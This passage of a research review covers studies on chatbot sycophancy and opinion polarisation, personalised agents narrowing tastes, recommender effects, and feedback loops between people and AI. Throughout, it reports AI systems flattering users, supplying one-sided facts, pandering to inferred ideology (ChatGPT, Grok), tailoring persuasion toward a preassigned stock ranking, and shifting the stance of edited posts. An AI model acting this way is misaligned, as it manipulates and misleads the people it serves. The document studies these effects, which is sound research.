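Extra time to think is harder to rule out as an explanation for the convergence. People who chatted had about three more minutes to reconsider a hasty first leaning. Those who chatted longer didn't converge more, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because every conversation lasted roughly three minutes. The more sycophantic conversations took just as long and produced hardly any convergence, so time can't be the whole explanation unless the extra flattery cancelled out its effect. Adding a group that spent three minutes thinking without AI would test this directly.

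### Political issues and personal conflicts

Other experiments have found that sycophantic chatbots do make people more extreme or more sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, covering gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some talked to the chatbot without special instructions, some to a version that affirmed their view, and some to one that questioned it. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

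The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and the other three issues. Talking to sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to disagreeable ones made them less so. The chatbot without special instructions had no effect on attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the study.

The third experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning better predicted how far apart people ended up than how much the chatbot agreed or flattered. Telling a chatbot to drop the compliments may therefore make little difference if it still leaves out opposing arguments.

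Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read one reply from an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The AI either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done. The researchers chose fairly ambiguous, low-stakes kinds of conflict, partly to avoid distressing anyone.

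On seven-point scales, people who got the endorsing AI rated themselves more in the right than those who got the disapproving AI, by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the two experiments with imagined conflicts and by 1.0 point with real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When they wrote to the other person, half of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who got the disapproving AI. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, people trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI than when it seemed to come from a human, but it influenced them just as much.

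On average, people felt more in the right when a chatbot endorsed them than when it disapproved. If both people in a quarrel consult a chatbot that endorses them, each may be less willing to apologise than if it had challenged them, which would leave them further apart.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies compared different things:

| Questions | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
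| Mostly economic decisions | Ordinary chatbot and no chat | Choices moved 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Mostly economic decisions | More sycophantic chatbot and no chat | No clear change in choices, but confidence moved 0.12 further apart |
| Political issues | Ordinary chatbot and a chat about pets | No effect on attitudes |
| Political issues | Sycophantic chatbot and a chat about pets | Attitudes became more extreme and more certain |
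| Personal conflicts | Endorsing AI and disapproving AI | People felt 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right |

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from their choice of comparison group. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the gap was about 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. A study with only those two groups could have concluded that sycophancy moves people apart, although neither group was further apart than people without AI.

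Conlon and Schwardmann object that the study by Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI. The study also had no neutral AI, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. But the endorsing chatbot in its live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. Many people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel therefore probably get a reply closer to that chatbot's than to the disapproving chatbot's.

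The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. The more sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made people surer of their first leaning without changing the gap between their choices. A political study that measures certainty may therefore find divergence where a study of choices wouldn't. Greater certainty could still affect later choices if it makes people less willing to listen to others who disagree.

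It is less clear how strongly the topic affects convergence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, convergence was 0.07 in tasks that involved morality and 0.16 in the others. The estimate for the moral tasks is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Sharing a few dollars with a stranger is also very different from a long quarrel with a sister, so the results may not apply to advice about personal conflicts.

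Political opinions may be harder to change because people have often heard the arguments on both sides, so they have less to learn from an ordinary chatbot. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, had probably never thought about their task before and had formed their leaning only moments earlier.

### Chatbots that appeal to one side's values

A chatbot can also argue for a fixed position and try to fit it to the user's values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans each talked to one of three chatbots. Before and after the conversation, they rated on an eight-point scale whether the country should spend less or more on defence. One chatbot argued for cuts and another for increases, both by appealing to fiscal responsibility, and the third was neutral.

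Average support fell by 0.44 points with the first chatbot, rose by 0.18 with the second and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the chatbot that argued for increases differed significantly from the neutral one.

Wise and colleagues also report a *backfire effect*, where people who disagree with a message become more committed to their own view. They say that more than half of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot that argued for higher spending resisted it. But 32 of the 62 kept the same rating, often after arguing fiercely, and only seven (11%) lowered it. This is slightly less than the 13% of liberals who lowered their rating after talking to the neutral chatbot.

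The evidence for backfire is slightly stronger among conservatives. Of the 35 who talked to the chatbot biased toward cuts, 12 raised their rating, compared with nine of the 35 who talked to the neutral one, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Some people became more emphatic in their written comments. One conservative first called safety "very important" and, after hearing the case for cuts, described defence as "a very huge necessity". Such comments can reveal changes that the ratings miss, since someone who already gives the lowest or highest rating can't go further. But they don't show how often people became more entrenched than they would have been without the chatbot. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 didn't finish the study. If some left because the chatbot annoyed them, the study would underestimate resistance.

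The chatbots influenced people more clearly when they argued for the side those people already favoured. Among liberals, 35% lowered their rating with the chatbot that argued for cuts, compared with 13% with the neutral one. Among conservatives, 48% raised their rating with the chatbot that argued for increases, compared with 26% with the neutral one. If liberals and conservatives each used a chatbot that argued for their own side, they would probably move apart. If they used the same chatbot, they could move in the same direction, since 37% of liberals also raised their rating with the chatbot that argued for increases.

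### Whether chatbots will become more sycophantic

Companies could undo the convergence by making their chatbots flatter people more. To check for this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less so than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024.

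This test used only each model's first reply to a user it knew nothing else about. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles and long conversations made several models more agreeable, so regular users may get more sycophancy than this test measured.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task. These differences are tiny, but they give companies no reason to add flattery. Switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 had a larger effect, raising ratings by 0.18 points for usefulness and 0.12 for enjoyment.

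In the experiments on politics and personal conflicts, people preferred the sycophantic AI, but the alternative was an AI that challenged them or disapproved of what they had done. Both findings fit Naveed and Fain's result that people want agreement only up to a point.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people seek advice mainly where it does the most harm. The ordinary chatbot brought people together by about 0.20 standard deviations whether or not they had wanted its help with that task. People wanted help more often with complex tasks and tasks that had a correct answer, and less often with moral tasks.

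### Who could still move apart

Chatbots are most likely to move people apart when they give people different facts depending on which side they are on. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested for this with AI-played users who had various political personalities but never stated their ideology. Over several turns about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, ChatGPT and Grok adjusted their answers to the ideology they could infer. No people took part, so the audit doesn't show whether those answers would change anyone's opinion. But in the political experiments, one-sided facts were what made people more extreme.

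Chatbot advice may also move people apart when they tell the chatbot to take their side, when they choose one that shares their politics, or when two people each ask about the same quarrel. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who rarely use AI converged less, but they didn't move apart.

Most of these results come from conversations that lasted only a few minutes. Calacci, a researcher who worked with Jain, told Penn State that we don't yet know the benefits or risks of extended interactions with AI models that resemble their users. Over several months, people might get better at noticing flattery, or they might stop asking anyone who disagrees with them for advice.

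A longer randomised trial could test whether chatbot advice moves people together or apart. Researchers would record which way people lean on political questions and in current personal disputes, then randomly assign them to use an ordinary chatbot with memory, the same chatbot without memory, or no chatbot for those topics. After two or three months, they would measure how far apart people were in their opinions, certainty and real choices, such as donations, and again after the trial ended. Where possible, they would recruit both people in a dispute.

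To compare any two of its groups, such a trial would need roughly 3,100 people across the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in the gap between two equally large sides. About 1,100 would be enough if people's opinions at the start and end had a correlation of 0.8.

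## Do personalised agents preserve people's tastes?

Personalised agents tend to preserve what a person likes most but lose some of their other tastes. In Salon's *AI is turning you basic*, Matz's team asked ChatGPT 100 times to recommend a Baskin-Robbins ice cream, posing as a different customer each time, and 96 times it suggested one of the two most popular flavours. They then set up an assistant for someone who had chosen Nutty Coconut 70% of the time and split the remaining choices evenly among three other flavours. Asked to choose the next 100 ice creams, the assistant picked Nutty Coconut every time.

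Suppose someone chooses Nutty Coconut 70% of the time and three other flavours 10% of the time each. If an assistant's job is to guess what this person would order today, it should always order Nutty Coconut, which will be right 70% of the time. An assistant that copied the person's proportions would be right only 52% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1). So an agent can make the best possible guess on each occasion and still leave someone who used to eat four flavours eating only one.

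In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Matz says that language models predict the most likely next word, and "by definition, that's average". But imitating the training data wouldn't by itself narrow the range this much, so preference tuning probably contributes. The request probably does too when it includes nothing about the user's tastes, since a shop assistant who knew nothing about a customer might also suggest a bestseller.

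### Two ways to misrepresent someone

An agent can make a person's choices less distinctive or less varied, and avoiding one problem can cause the other. Suppose Nora picks six films for her holiday: three little-known documentaries, a comedy, a drama and a thriller. Two agents then each pick six films for her.

| Who chose | Films | Median share of the public that has seen them | Effective number of genres |
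|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Three documentaries, a comedy, a drama and a thriller | 11% | 3.5 |
| Generic agent | The biggest hit in each of six genres | 40% | 6.0 |
| Personalised agent | Five little-known documentaries and a thriller | 2% | 1.6 |

Neither agent's list is much like the one Nora made herself. The generic agent recommends a more varied set of films than she chose, but it gives the same six to everyone else who asks. The personalised agent's list is more unusual than hers, but nearly all documentaries.

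### Choosing between pages people already liked

Matz and colleagues looked for this trade-off in two studies. The first, released in 2025, used data from 1,000 American Facebook users collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers took 100 pages the person followed, paired them at random, and had GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. The generic agent knew nothing about the user. The personalised agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line description that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random.

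Both agents favoured popular pages. The generic agent reduced distinctiveness by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalised one by 0.08. But the personalised agent reduced topical diversity, the spread of a person's pages over categories such as sport and music, by 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. The typical personality of a page's followers also varied slightly less from page to page with the personalised agent, and slightly more with the generic one.

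These effects are small, probably in part because the agents could only choose pages that the user already followed. A more serious weakness is that the study compared the agents' choices with random picks and didn't ask users which page in each pair they preferred. Anyone with consistent preferences is likely to choose less varied pages than random picks would give. If people also lean towards popular things, their own choices could have looked just as "flattened" as the agents' did.

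### Agents compared with people's own choices

The second study, which the team added in the 2026 revision, has a better comparison. It involved 348 people who had uploaded at least four weeks of their ChatGPT history. They browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and chose at least ten items from each. Agents based on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items for each person. The personalised agent used a 20-line description of the person that another model had written from their chats.

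The generic agent's choices were far less distinctive than people's own (by 2.20 standard deviations) but more diverse in topic (by 0.29). The personalised agent's choices were more distinctive than people's own (by 0.74), about equally diverse in topic, and lower in "psychological diversity" (by 0.18). The researchers use this term for how much the descriptions of the chosen items differ, as measured by embeddings, so it measures little about psychology. Differences in text length are the main problem with such measures, but these descriptions were all of similar length.

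Columbia Business School, where Matz works, summarised the first version of the paper as showing that both generic and personalised agents push people towards the mainstream. The second study supports this for generic agents but mostly not for personalised ones.

It is less clear that the personalised agent's extra distinctiveness is good. People's own choices were 0.98 standard deviations less distinctive than a random draw from the catalogue, so people lean towards popular items. The agent's choices were only 0.24 standard deviations less distinctive, so their popularity was closer to that of a random draw than to that of people's own choices. The agent may have given too little weight to popularity, which people can have good reasons to care about. For example, a film that many others have seen is easier to talk about.

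### Choosing one item at a time

Matz and colleagues also varied what the agents knew and how they chose. Some agents saw the items the person had already picked from the same catalogue, and had to choose different ones. Some picked the whole list at once, and others picked one item at a time. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the agents' choices differed from people's own. "None" means no statistically significant difference.

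| What the agent knew | How it chose | Distinctiveness | Topical diversity | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Nothing | One at a time | −2.44 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| Summary of chats | All at once | +0.74 | None | −0.18 |
| Summary of chats | One at a time | +0.57 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| Person's picks | All at once | −0.20 | None | −0.29 |
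| Person's picks | One at a time | +0.49 | −1.58 | −1.04 |
| Summary and picks | All at once | +0.69 | None | None |
| Summary and picks | One at a time | +0.71 | −0.83 | −0.65 |

Every agent's choices were less varied when it picked items one at a time, and the generic agent lost its advantage in diversity. The researchers conclude that picking one at a time also worsens the loss of distinctiveness, but the results only partly support this, because the agent that saw only the person's picks became more distinctive when it chose that way.

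An agent that picks a whole list at once can balance it. The generic agent that picked one item at a time had no record of what it had already chosen, so it could keep returning to the same kind of film. When an agent could see the person's picks, the researchers added each of the agent's own choices to that record. If the agent chose a thriller, its next request contained one more sign that the person liked thrillers.

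These losses may matter more in daily life than the smaller losses when an agent chooses a whole list at once, because someone who asks an agent for a film every Friday gets one pick at a time. But they also seem avoidable, since the agent that had both kinds of information and chose everything at once showed no measurable loss of variety. Matz's team also suggests a dial that users could set to "Spot on," "Me with a twist" or "Wild card".

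### Unusual people and unusual choices

Personalised agents can match people's tastes on average and still misrepresent individuals. Suppose Ann likes obscure films and Bob likes hits. If their agents both choose moderately obscure films, the average distinctiveness of the choices may not change, but Ann's will have become more conventional and Bob's less so.

In the second study, people who had made unusual choices were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their agents, nor were people who had chosen a wide variety more likely to get variety. The main exception was the agent that was given only the person's own picks, especially when it chose the whole list at once.

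Poor information may explain much of this failure. A summary of someone's ChatGPT history may reveal a lot about their job but very little about which films they like. The more successful agent also had an advantage, because the researchers compared its choices with picks it had already seen. It is therefore too early to conclude that agents can't preserve individual differences. They probably need a record of the relevant choices, but an agent with such a record lost the most variety when it chose one item at a time.

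The distinctiveness scores also don't reveal whether different people's agents chose the same little-known books.

### Suggesting is different from choosing

The study also tested a milder use of AI, which was to order the catalogue before people made their own choices. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the catalogue in random order, in an order GPT-5.2 generated for a general audience, or in an order it personalised for them. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied people's choices were, except that those who saw the personalised order made slightly less distinctive choices than those who saw the random one.

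Everyone could still see all 150 items, though, and had to choose at least ten. A shortlist of five would leave much less room for a person's own taste. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at Spotify, argues that people will remain the final judges of entertainment and art, but that agents may filter the options first. In that case, people's choices would depend heavily on which options the agents left out.

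Neither study shows that anyone's tastes changed. Columbia's summary says that people who rely on AI agents make more similar and less varied decisions, but nobody in either study relied on one. The agents made hypothetical choices, and the participants didn't watch the films or listen to the podcasts. The best available evidence on what happens to tastes over time comes from an older technology.

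### What recommender systems did to taste

Recommender systems, which suggest products, films or songs based on data about users and items, have been common since the 2000s. Researchers soon noticed that these systems could make each person's choices more varied but also more similar to other people's. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Four people each listen to a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to listen to A and B. Each person now listens to two items instead of one, but the number of different items the group listens to has fallen from four to two.

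In a 2019 field experiment, Lee and Hosanagar found that variety within each person's choices stayed the same or rose, while variety across the whole group fell. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) describes a 2014 study by Nguyen, Hui and colleagues in which people who followed recommendations ended up with more varied content than people who didn't.

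Holtz and colleagues found the opposite on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, the app recommended ten podcasts to each of 852,937 subscribers who had never played one there. One randomly chosen group saw podcasts that software had selected for them, mostly based on the music they listened to. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalisation increased podcast listening by 28.9%. Among people who listened to any podcasts, it reduced the variety of each person's listening by 11.5% and increased the differences between listeners by 6%.

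Matz's generic and personalised agents differed in the same direction as the Spotify result, but on Spotify real people decided what to play. The 11.5% fall isn't a clean causal estimate, because personalisation also changed who listened at all. There was still a fall after a statistical adjustment for this, though some of it may have come from podcasts that had fewer category labels.

The type of recommender matters. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, simulated traditional recommenders and found that these mainly reduced the differences between users and hardly changed the variety within each user's choices. Personalised systems can therefore have opposite effects, depending on the data they use and what researchers compare them with.

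### Whether the changes last

The Spotify experiment also tested whether two weeks of personalised suggestions had a lasting effect. During the experiment, variety also fell by 3.3% in parts of the app that the researchers hadn't changed, which suggested that people had begun to look for different things. But in the following weeks the effects shrank quickly and some disappeared, much like the short-lived shifts in preference that Simon and colleagues found. Years of use might still cause lasting change, but a longer comparison wasn't possible because Spotify later gave both groups the personalised shelf.

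Recommendations can also affect what people expect to like. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment with more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site. For each user, the researchers randomly divided the films the site would have recommended into three groups: films it held back, films it only asked the user about, and films it recommended. Users watched 1.2% of the films the site held back. Asking about a film raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the share by 1.8 points. When people had been unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectations towards the site's predicted rating. So people seem to treat a recommendation as evidence of what they will enjoy, which is a form of informational influence.

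Recommender systems can influence people's opinions even of something they have just watched. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) describes laboratory experiments in which the rating a system displayed could anchor people's own ratings of television programmes.

Recommendations might also widen tastes. Porcaro and colleagues had 110 people from Southern Europe, most of whom knew little about electronic music, listen to a three-minute mix on each of 20 weekdays. Half heard a wide range of electronic music and half a narrow range. In a typical session, 15 people in the first group opened the playlist to explore further, compared with 9 in the second, although the first group seemed to like the music slightly less. Four weeks after the last mix, the share of people who were fairly open to electronic music had risen from 73% to 86% in the first group and from 76%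 to 82% in the second. These changes amount to only a handful of people, and the study had no comparison group that went without the mixes. Still, the results suggest that a recommender optimised only for immediate approval may miss things that would make people curious.

### Personal arguments for a ranking chosen in advance

An agent can also use what it knows about people to persuade them. In June 2026, ChatGPT gained a personal finance feature that lets users connect their accounts and save "financial memories". In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested how such knowledge affects decisions. They had 240 Americans with some investing experience rank three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. All three stocks were reasonable choices. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned without regard to the participant's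 preferences.

For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income, household and age. It also matched its writing style to the personality of half of the participants, chosen independently of the first half. Neither change affected the evidence about the stocks or the order of the arguments.

When the AI gave people arguments based on their circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without such arguments. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking, by 1.48 points instead of 0.98, where 4 points is the greatest possible distance between two rankings. Matching the AI's style to the person had no reliable effect.

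People rated the personalised advice as much more tailored to their situation (5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39) and said it had influenced them more. But they didn't rate the AI as clearly more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Knowing about the influence didn't prevent it, just as warnings didn't prevent the influence of biased writing assistants.

Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, and those ratings shifted towards the AI's ranking by about the same amount with and without personal arguments. Personalisation may therefore have swayed close decisions without changing how much people liked each stock. The result is also limited because no real money was at stake and the researchers asked for the second ranking straight after the conversation.

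Even so, the experiment shows that an agent can tailor its reasons to each person without tailoring its recommendation. Rahman and colleagues rotated the AI's ranking among all six possible orders, so the AI didn't push everyone towards the same stock. But a commercial system could do that while giving a nurse, a retired teacher and a young father each a different reason to buy it.

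## Do small effects grow through feedback between people and AI?

Most of the effects in these experiments are small, and most come from a single session. They would matter much more if they grew through a feedback loop, in which AI output changes people who then influence what AI systems or other people say next. Researchers have good evidence for some links in such loops, but they have not yet shown a complete loop shifting the opinions of a real population.

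Feedback between people and AI can enlarge a small effect without making it grow indefinitely. Suppose AI shifts average opinion by 0.1 points, and each round of feedback adds a shift half as large as the last. The total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which adds up to 0.2 points. If each shift is 90% as large as the last, the total is 1 point. The total grows without limit only if each shift is at least as large as the last. The relative size of successive shifts can therefore matter more than the size of the original effect.

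That share may differ between three kinds of loop: one person repeatedly using the same system, people influencing each other through AI-edited messages, and developers retraining models on text that earlier models influenced.

### One person and one system

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people that tested whether a slight bias can grow. In the main experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65.3% of new sets.

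Another 50 people did the task with this network. In each round, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they had shown no overall bias (49.9% of their answers were "more sad"). The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first 50 rounds with the network to 61.4% in the last 50. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces, so they had picked up its bias and weren't just copying its answers.

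The network exaggerated the bias because the more common answer is the safest guess when the right one is hard to predict. An assistant guessing someone's next ice cream always picks the favourite for much the same reason. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on correct answers with a three-point bias added, and it reproduced the bias at the same size. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time.

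People who learned from other people didn't develop the same bias. A new group studied the first group's answers and then said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which wasn't significantly more often than the first group. Another group did the task while seeing the new group's answers instead of the network's, and its bias didn't grow. Participants changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with a person and 33% of disagreements with the network.

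Believing that the answers came from an AI contributed to the difference. Participants who thought the network was a person ended at 55.3%. Those who saw human answers labelled as AI ended at 54.6%, whereas the same kind of answers had little effect when labelled as human.

The experiment ran the feedback loop only once. The network learned from one group and influenced another, but nobody retrained it on the second group's answers. Since that group ended up more biased than the first, a second pass might have increased the bias further. But the growth within the experiment is what we would expect if people were gradually learning a fixed bias, and at 61.4% they were still below the network's 65.3%. The first group had also nearly corrected its bias without help. That bias fell from 6.7 points in the first quarter of the task to 1.9 points after that, but the network's training data included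 the early mistakes.

A similar effect occurred with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing such images and 38.2% afterwards. The figure hardly changed in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

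Glickman and Sharot also found that feedback can improve people's judgement. In a task about the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm made people more biased by a comparable amount, but they thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one had. The study didn't test whether these changes lasted.

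Feedback can occur within a single chatbot conversation, because the user's messages also affect the chatbot's answers. Mehta and colleagues found that users and chatbots influenced each other in chat logs, but the logs came only from people who believed that chatbots had harmed them.

### Messages that AI has edited

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered users an AI tool for improving their posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools change the opinion in a post. They asked nine language models to improve human-written posts or turn human-written arguments into new posts on 13 contested topics, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with those of human texts whose stance was known.

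The edits shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Gemma 3, a Google model, made posts from Twitter more favourable to every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the shift may come from a generally positive tone. The models' stated opinions only roughly predicted how they would edit, with a correlation of 0.41. On atheism, the stated opinions were favourable, but the edits tended to shift posts the other way.

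Software rather than human readers judged the edited posts, so the measured shifts depend on the software's accuracy. No users decided whether to accept the edits, so the shifts describe what happens when people accept all of them.

To work out what such edits could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence. Each person has an innate opinion that never changes. In every round, they form a new opinion from two parts:

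new opinion = λ · innate opinion + (1 − λ) · average of neighbours' edited opinions

Here λ is stubbornness, between 0 and 1. The AI turns a neighbour's opinion x into

edited opinion = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

where ν is the one opinion that editing leaves unchanged, and a lower m means heavier editing. The effect is like giving everyone an extra neighbour who always holds opinion ν.

Suppose people give 30% of the weight to their innate opinion (λ = 0.3) and 70% to what they read. The average innate opinion is 0.45, slightly against. AI editing moves each post 20% of the way (m = 0.8) towards the AI's position of 0.7 (ν = 0.7). The first round of editing shifts the average expressed opinion by (1 − 0.8) × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.05, to 0.50. After reading the edited posts, people hold an average opinion of 0.485. Their next posts start from there and are edited too, so the average rises to 0.505,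 then 0.516, and settles at about 0.53. The lasting shift in people's opinions is therefore 0.08, larger than the 0.05 shift in posts from the first round of editing, and it moves the average opinion from slightly against to slightly in favour.

If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

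In the example this is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. The bottom of the fraction equals 1 − m(1 − λ), and m(1 − λ) is the share of each shift that comes back in the next round. Here are the results for other levels of stubbornness, with the rest unchanged:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Share that comes back | Multiplier | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 56% | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.04 |
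| 0.7 | 24% | 0.4 | 0.02 |

So the network amplifies the bias only if people are fairly easily influenced, and even then the average can't go past ν. If the AI stopped editing, opinion in the model would drift back to 0.45, though real people might by then have adopted the new opinion as their own.

The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with edits based on Gemma 3's. When 60% of users had their posts about abortion edited, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This is the highest result across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions, and the ratio can be high simply because the one-off bias is tiny, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

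These results all concern the average opinion, not how widely opinions are spread. The same equations also apply to the gap between two equally large camps that never talk to each other. If the camps' average opinions start at 0.3 and 0.6, they end at 0.43 and 0.63 with the example's values, so the gap shrinks by about a third. If editing instead added the same amount to every post, the gap would stay the same.

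### Simulated group discussions

People also consult AI separately and then talk to each other. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (October 2026), Grisold and Schneider simulated 50,000 group discussions of this kind, with language models playing both the people and the AI. Groups of four similar people or seven more varied ones discussed 50 controversial statements, such as the claim that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children.

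Over seven rounds, each simulated person gave a rating on a five-point scale with a short reason, and then saw another person's rating and usually an AI's. The researchers told the AI to agree, disagree or stay neutral. They gave it the person's latest answer, a profile that included details such as religion, or no information about the person. They compared the final average ratings with those of groups that had no AI.

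In varied groups, a neutral AI without people's profiles changed the average rating by 0.07 points. A disagreeing AI changed it by 0.12 points, or 0.21 with profiles. In groups of similar people, the neutral AI changed it by 0.12 points. Grisold and Schneider think that similar people push each other towards extremes and that a neutral AI interrupts this.

Their main measure can't confirm that explanation, because it records the size of each change but not its direction. This also means that random differences add up instead of cancelling out. Even two sets of discussions without AI would differ slightly, so some of the 0.07 may be noise.

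Simulations can show what follows from a set of assumptions and suggest what to test on real people, but they can't show how strongly real people would react. In this case, the researchers chose to have the simulated people remember exactly their last four encounters. The simulated people may also have been too alike, as in most of the datasets Ahn and colleagues examined.

Grisold and Schneider present their findings as hypotheses, and two of them already have some support from experiments with real people. Eder and colleagues found that people's opinions moved more towards an assistant that disagreed with them. Rahman and colleagues found that arguments based on people's circumstances changed more stock rankings.

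### Models retrained on what they have influenced

Developers train new models partly on recent writing and on people's ratings, and earlier models may have influenced both. One worry is *model collapse*, where models get worse because they learn from other models' output. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reports on research suggesting that even tiny amounts of real human data may prevent this. But preventing model collapse wouldn't necessarily protect people's opinions, because the people who write the human data may have got their views from a chatbot.

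In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could end in *lock-in*, where one set of beliefs becomes persistently dominant and the alternatives fade away. In their mathematical model, a group of users tries to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps making noisy but unbiased measurements, and tells the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these reports and shares the result with everyone. Users treat the result as new evidence, although it partly consists of their own reports. They become surer, report this to the AI, and count the same evidence again when the AI sends it back.

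Small effects grow if the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI, is more than 1. Trust here means the weight that one gives to the other's stated confidence. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. If both are 0.09, the product is 0.81, so an effect shrinks each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. After ten rounds, only 12% of it is left, and the users learn the truth from their own measurements. If both are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after ten rounds the effect is nearly seven times as large as at the start. Errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh everything people learn later, and the whole group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

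A system with a billion users may still not exceed the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, and nobody has measured either kind of trust. The model also assumes that users never realise the AI is repeating their own views.

The researchers then had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discuss opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy served as an authority that summarised the agents' beliefs and sent them the summary. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers set how much the agents trusted the authority, gave them no new evidence, and used the same model for every role.

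Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on another website over about a year. They used software to extract the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics or religion. The website switched to a new model version four times, and they had enough data to test three of these switches. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend suggests that the switch was responsible.

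Even if it was, the cause needn't be retraining on data from people whom AI had influenced. A new version may be better at some tasks or refuse certain requests, and users may change what they ask in response. The researchers had no direct evidence about the training data and assumed that each version had learned from newer data produced by similar users. What people type is also a poor guide to what they believe, since someone who stops asking a chatbot about abortion may not have changed her mind.

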